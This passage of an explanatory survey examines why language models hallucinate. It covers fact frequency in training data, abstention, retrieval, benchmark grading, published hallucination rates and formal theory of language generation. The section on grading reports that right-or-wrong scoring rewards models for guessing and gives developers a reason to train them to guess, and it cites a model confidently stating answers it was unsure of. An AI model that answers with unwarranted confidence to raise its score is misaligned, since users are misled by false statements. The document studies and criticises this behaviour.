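Kandpal and colleagues also compared five corpora and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them. Rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding another web corpus may therefore mostly add text about already common facts, which is another reason a larger corpus helps only slowly with rare ones.

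### Models with open training data

Some developers now publish a model's complete training data, so researchers no longer have to estimate what it contains. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. The researchers searched the corpus for the names of people, places and other entities, and picked some that were common and some that appeared exactly once. Another language model wrote four-option questions from the training passages. For comparison, the researchers added questions about events after the training data ended.

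| OLMo 2 model | Common entities | Entities seen once | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 87% | 54% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion parameters | 88% | 61% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion parameters | 92% | 68% | 44% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the smallest one knows about 38% of the answers about entities seen once, and the largest about 58%. These figures are much higher than Lu and Zhang's results would suggest. OLMo 2 models are more than a hundred times larger than theirs, which probably helps. The test is also easier, because a model can rule out unlikely options without being able to produce the answer. A search for exact names also misses passages that refer to the same entity in another way.

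The figures for later events are probably too low. Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly at least once without seeing the options. They did this to exclude facts the models might already have known, but it also removed facts a model could have guessed or worked out. Without this filter, accuracy was still lower on later events than on material from the corpus, though the size of the gap varied.

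In the same study's mathematics test, the largest model solved 90% of school-level word problems that were in its training data and 88% of unseen problems from the same collection. It solved 83% of the unseen problems when their names and numbers were changed. For factual questions, the gap between seen and unseen material was 30–40 percentage points. This is some of the most direct evidence that accuracy falls much less on new questions when a rule determines the answer. The mathematical comparison is fairer than the factual one because both sets of problems come from one collection, whereas the seen and unseen factual questions differ in topic and source.

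Frequency predicts recall in other tests of OLMo models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, in several languages and from early in pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models continued to learn and forget facts throughout pretraining, so they don't simply accumulate facts in order of frequency.

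The kind of fact also matters. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that OLMo-7B had more trouble with questions whose answer is a person than with those whose answer is a place. This is probably because the model's training data contained many more prominent people than prominent places, so there were more plausible wrong answers to choose from.

A fact's frequency is also hard to separate from the prominence of its subject. A famous person appears in more documents, in more varied wordings and alongside more related facts, some of which may help a model infer the answer. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models continued pretraining on updated information, and the best predictor of whether a model would learn the new facts about an entity was how often that entity had appeared before. Prominence may therefore make a fact easier to learn as well as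 more common, and a plot of accuracy against frequency would combine the two effects.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behaved much as they did on rare real concepts when tested on invented ones. Appearing in the training data therefore seems to make little difference for such rare concepts.

### Familiar wording and known facts

If unfamiliar contexts caused hallucination, we could predict hallucination from how much of a question's wording appears in the training corpus. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two RedPajama models whose training corpus they had indexed. They measured how often the short phrases in each question and answer occurred in that corpus. In their main results, they counted any answer that did not exactly match a reference answer as a hallucination.

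Each measure's score is the probability that it would rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so a useless measure would score 0.5. On the two general-knowledge tests, the frequency of the question's phrases scored about 0.6. On questions about a passage the model could read, it had no measurable predictive value. The probability the model gave its answer was a better predictor on all three tests.

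Combining the two kinds of information helped a little. The researchers trained simple decision trees to sort answers into correct and wrong, using equal numbers of each. Adding the frequencies raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on the passage questions. On NQ-Open, the other general-knowledge test, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but the results varied widely between runs. Part of that gain came from recognising failures that were not false statements, in which the model had started a new question instead of answering.

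Coverage may still matter despite the weak result. The measure averages raw counts, so a common phrase such as "what is the" can outweigh a rare name, although removing such phrases changed the results only slightly. An exact search also misses paraphrases. The study is correlational, so even a strong link wouldn't show that familiar wording prevents errors.

Kandpal and colleagues' counts help explain why familiar wording is a poor guide. They also counted the documents that mention only the subject of a question, or only its answer. When fewer than five documents mentioned the two together, neither count was related to accuracy any longer. A model may have been trained on thousands of documents about a person and thousands about a city, but without text that connects them, it has little evidence that the person was born there.

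## Whether declining to answer or looking things up removes the floor

The question-answering program that Kalai and colleagues describe never hallucinates, because it replies "I don't know" to anything outside its calculator and database. The sparsity argument therefore has a gap. A lack of data limits how many questions a system can answer correctly, but it produces false statements only if the system also answers the questions it lacks data for.

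When questions are equally likely and unrelated, a memoriser gains almost no correct answers by guessing on questions it hasn't seen. With 365 possible answers and as many random training examples as questions, a memoriser that guesses on unseen questions is right 63.3% of the time and wrong 36.7% of the time. If it declines to answer them, it is right 63.2% of the time and never wrong.

A system that declines whenever it lacks the answer doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because they apply to calibrated models and such a system is miscalibrated. Santosh Vempala, who worked with Kalai on these bounds, said in a 2025 talk that there was no reason in principle why later training couldn't reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

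### Telling known from unknown

The database program can check whether it has an answer, but a language model has no list of stored facts to consult. Guo and Li calculated that recognising a known fact also takes memory. Declining therefore helps only to the extent that the model can identify the questions it can answer.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a test and is wrong whenever it tries one of the others.

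| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Declines half the questions at random | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Declines 80% of the questions it doesn't know and 10% of those it does | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| Declines exactly the questions it doesn't know | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Declining at random halves both the errors and the correct answers, so 40% of the answers given are still wrong. The third model imperfectly separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, but it avoids four fifths of the errors and loses only a tenth of the correct answers.

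Real models have some information about whether their answers are likely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity, or its reply when asked how certain it was, helped predict whether an answer was correct. Inconsistent answers to related questions are another sign of guessing. The small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained were also less confident about people absent from their training data than about people in it.

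However, a model may not act on this information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Better training on when to decline could prevent errors like these. It would help less when a model is sure of a wrong answer, because there is then no sign that the answer is doubtful.

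More capable models aren't necessarily better at judging when to decline. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models generally hallucinated less when a task called for an answer, but did not necessarily do better when the right response was to refuse. It also cites a warning that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

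### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns none, so the model scores best by always answering. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

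A developer who wants high scores on these tests therefore has a reason to train models to guess. A model that never hallucinated and always admitted uncertainty would score lower than an otherwise identical model that guessed whenever it was unsure.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Some school exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The expected score from answering is

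p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The first version of the paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 makes it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds.) A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when t is 0.5. When t is 0.75, it loses 0.6 points.

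Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. If only correct answers count, o4-mini leads by two points per hundred questions. If each error loses more than about 0.04 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so even the newer model would have done slightly better by declining every question and scoring 0.

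The same figures give an estimate of how well the newer model picked out the questions it would have got wrong. Assuming it would have done about as well as the older model if it had to answer everything, it declined about two thirds of those questions, but only about one in twelve of the questions it would have got right. The estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but random abstention would not produce this pattern.

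Stating the threshold also makes it easier for an auditor to check a model's judgement, by asking the same questions at several values of t and seeing whether the model answers less often, and makes fewer errors, as t rises. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for the ideal, in which a model answers exactly when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. Unlike the calibration that pretraining encourages, this doesn't require a model to spread its answers over dates it can't choose between.

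Declining to answer when unsure would still not eliminate errors. A model that answers only when it is more than 75% sure, and judges its own certainty accurately, can be wrong on up to a quarter of the questions it answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers that limit, but the model then withholds many answers that would have been correct.

### Errors and abstentions in current models

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. OpenAI also lowered the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares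 models, reported a rate of 51% for Astra.

Much of that gap can come from the choice of questions and the denominator. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A rate of 51% therefore doesn't mean that half of Astra's answers are false. At that rate, a model that answered half of all questions correctly would answer about another quarter incorrectly.

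The figure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above 0.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a harder version that drops the questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46, which implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly.

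The table lists these models with the two from OpenAI's comparison, using the same definitions. The tests differ, so only models that took the same test can be compared.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |
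| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it had the highest overall score. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the November list, at 4%. But Argon's overall score was not in the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of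 the questions correctly.

A model can decline more of the questions it would get wrong without giving up correct answers. On the earlier version of the test, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Newer models don't always decline more, though. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models' overall scores differed by less than the margin of error.

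*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on another Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of OpenAI's test. That figure doesn't show how many of the other 29.8% were errors and how many were abstentions. The notes do give an error rate for ECLeKTic, a test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrong, the lowest share of any model in the comparison.

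### Looking the answer up

A model doesn't have to remember a fact if it can look it up. In retrieval, a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's context. A stranger's birthday is still an arbitrary fact, but reading a date from a page is a general skill, like addition, that works for names the model has never seen. How often the fact appeared in the training corpus then matters much less, and the page may be newer than the corpus.

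Retrieval nearly solves tests made up of short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. An estimated 3% of the questions are faulty, so there is little room for improvement. The two models in OpenAI's comparison answered fewer than a quarter correctly, but they are also smaller, so search doesn't account for the whole difference.

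A model with search must still recognise when it lacks an answer. Suppose a search finds a page with the answer for 90% of questions, and the model misreads 2% of those pages. If it makes something up whenever the search fails, it is wrong on 11.8% of all questions. If it declines nine out of ten times when the search fails, it is wrong on 2.8%. Roig found that models differ widely in how often they make up an answer when asked about details missing from the documents provided.

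Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails to find the answer, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. Search also can't help much with errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Models can still make errors on harder questions even when a search succeeds. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and had another model ask follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source was wrong, didn't exist or didn't support the claim. For these three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that failed, so one long answer can contain many hallucinations. For programming, the judge checked each response as a whole for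 invented software packages and functions.

Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates may no longer be typical.

Many of the remaining failures involved a real source that didn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A shortage of training data doesn't explain well why the model named the right document but described it wrongly.

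In a conversation, a model's own mistakes become part of its context. Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated more in later turns as they built on earlier errors. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning didn't always reduce them further.

The 30% figure is not comparable with the 5% error rate on SimpleQA. Half of the research questions concerned papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and a true claim with a bad citation counted as a hallucination. Some of the 30% may also be errors by the judge. In a check of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

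### What caution costs in breadth

A system can avoid errors by sticking to a few safe outputs, as the database program does. To study what a system loses by doing this, theorists use a model called language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. Here a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings. An algorithm knows which languages are possible but not which one is the true language, K. An adversary lists the strings of K one by one and eventually includes them all. After each new string, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary hasn't listed yet. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

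Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for any countable collection of languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). This was surprising because earlier work had shown that, for many such collections, no algorithm can identify which language is K.

An algorithm can succeed without identifying K by outputting only numbers that must be in K. Suppose each language consists of the multiples of some whole number, K is the multiples of 4, and the adversary lists 12 first. Every multiple of 12 is also a multiple of 4, so an algorithm that outputs only multiples of 12 never makes an error, but it misses two thirds of K. An algorithm that outputs only powers of 12 also never makes an error, but the share of K it covers shrinks towards zero as the numbers grow.

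Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, measure both breadth and errors. For breadth, they put the strings of K in a fixed order and take the share of the first n strings that the algorithm ever outputs. As n grows, this share may settle down or keep fluctuating. The lower density is the lowest level it keeps approaching, and the upper density is the highest. The hallucination rate is

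lim sup (number of errors in the first t steps) / t

as t grows, or the highest level that the share of errors keeps approaching. An algorithm that errs only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors but has a rate of zero.

Whether a model must make errors to achieve breadth depends on how much breadth is required. Kalai and colleagues summarise a result by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or miss some valid ones. But Kleinberg and Wei later showed that, for any countable collection of languages, an algorithm can make only finitely many errors and still achieve a lower density of one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it can't output strings the adversary has already listed, and those may make up the other half.

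Panigrahi and colleagues study collections too large to number in this way. One of their theorems states that, for some collections, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid new string. The collection of all infinite sets of strings is an example, and the proof takes only a few lines:

1. The adversary lists a string.
2. The algorithm outputs a different one.
3. The adversary leaves that output out of K for good, and next lists a string that neither side has used.
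4. This continues forever, and K is defined as the set of strings that the adversary lists.

K is an infinite set, so it belongs to the collection, and it contains none of the strings the algorithm outputs. The adversary can always construct such a K because the collection contains every infinite set of strings, so no number of examples can show whether the next string is valid. Arbitrary facts have the same lack of structure, although real facts don't change in response to a model's output.

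Another of their theorems covers cases between these extremes. For any breadth α up to one half and any hallucination rate β above zero, there is a collection for which some algorithm achieves both. No algorithm can improve on either figure for that collection, even by sacrificing the other completely. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, an algorithm can cover 30% of K while erring at 10% of the steps, but more caution wouldn't bring the rate below 10% and more guessing wouldn't raise coverage above 30%.

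These theorems don't give an error rate for a real corpus, because the adversary eventually lists every valid string and the results concern only the long run. The errors come from a lack of structure in the collection and would occur even with unlimited data. The formal model also requires an output at every step. An algorithm allowed to reply "I don't know" could avoid all errors even when every infinite set is possible, but it would never produce anything new.
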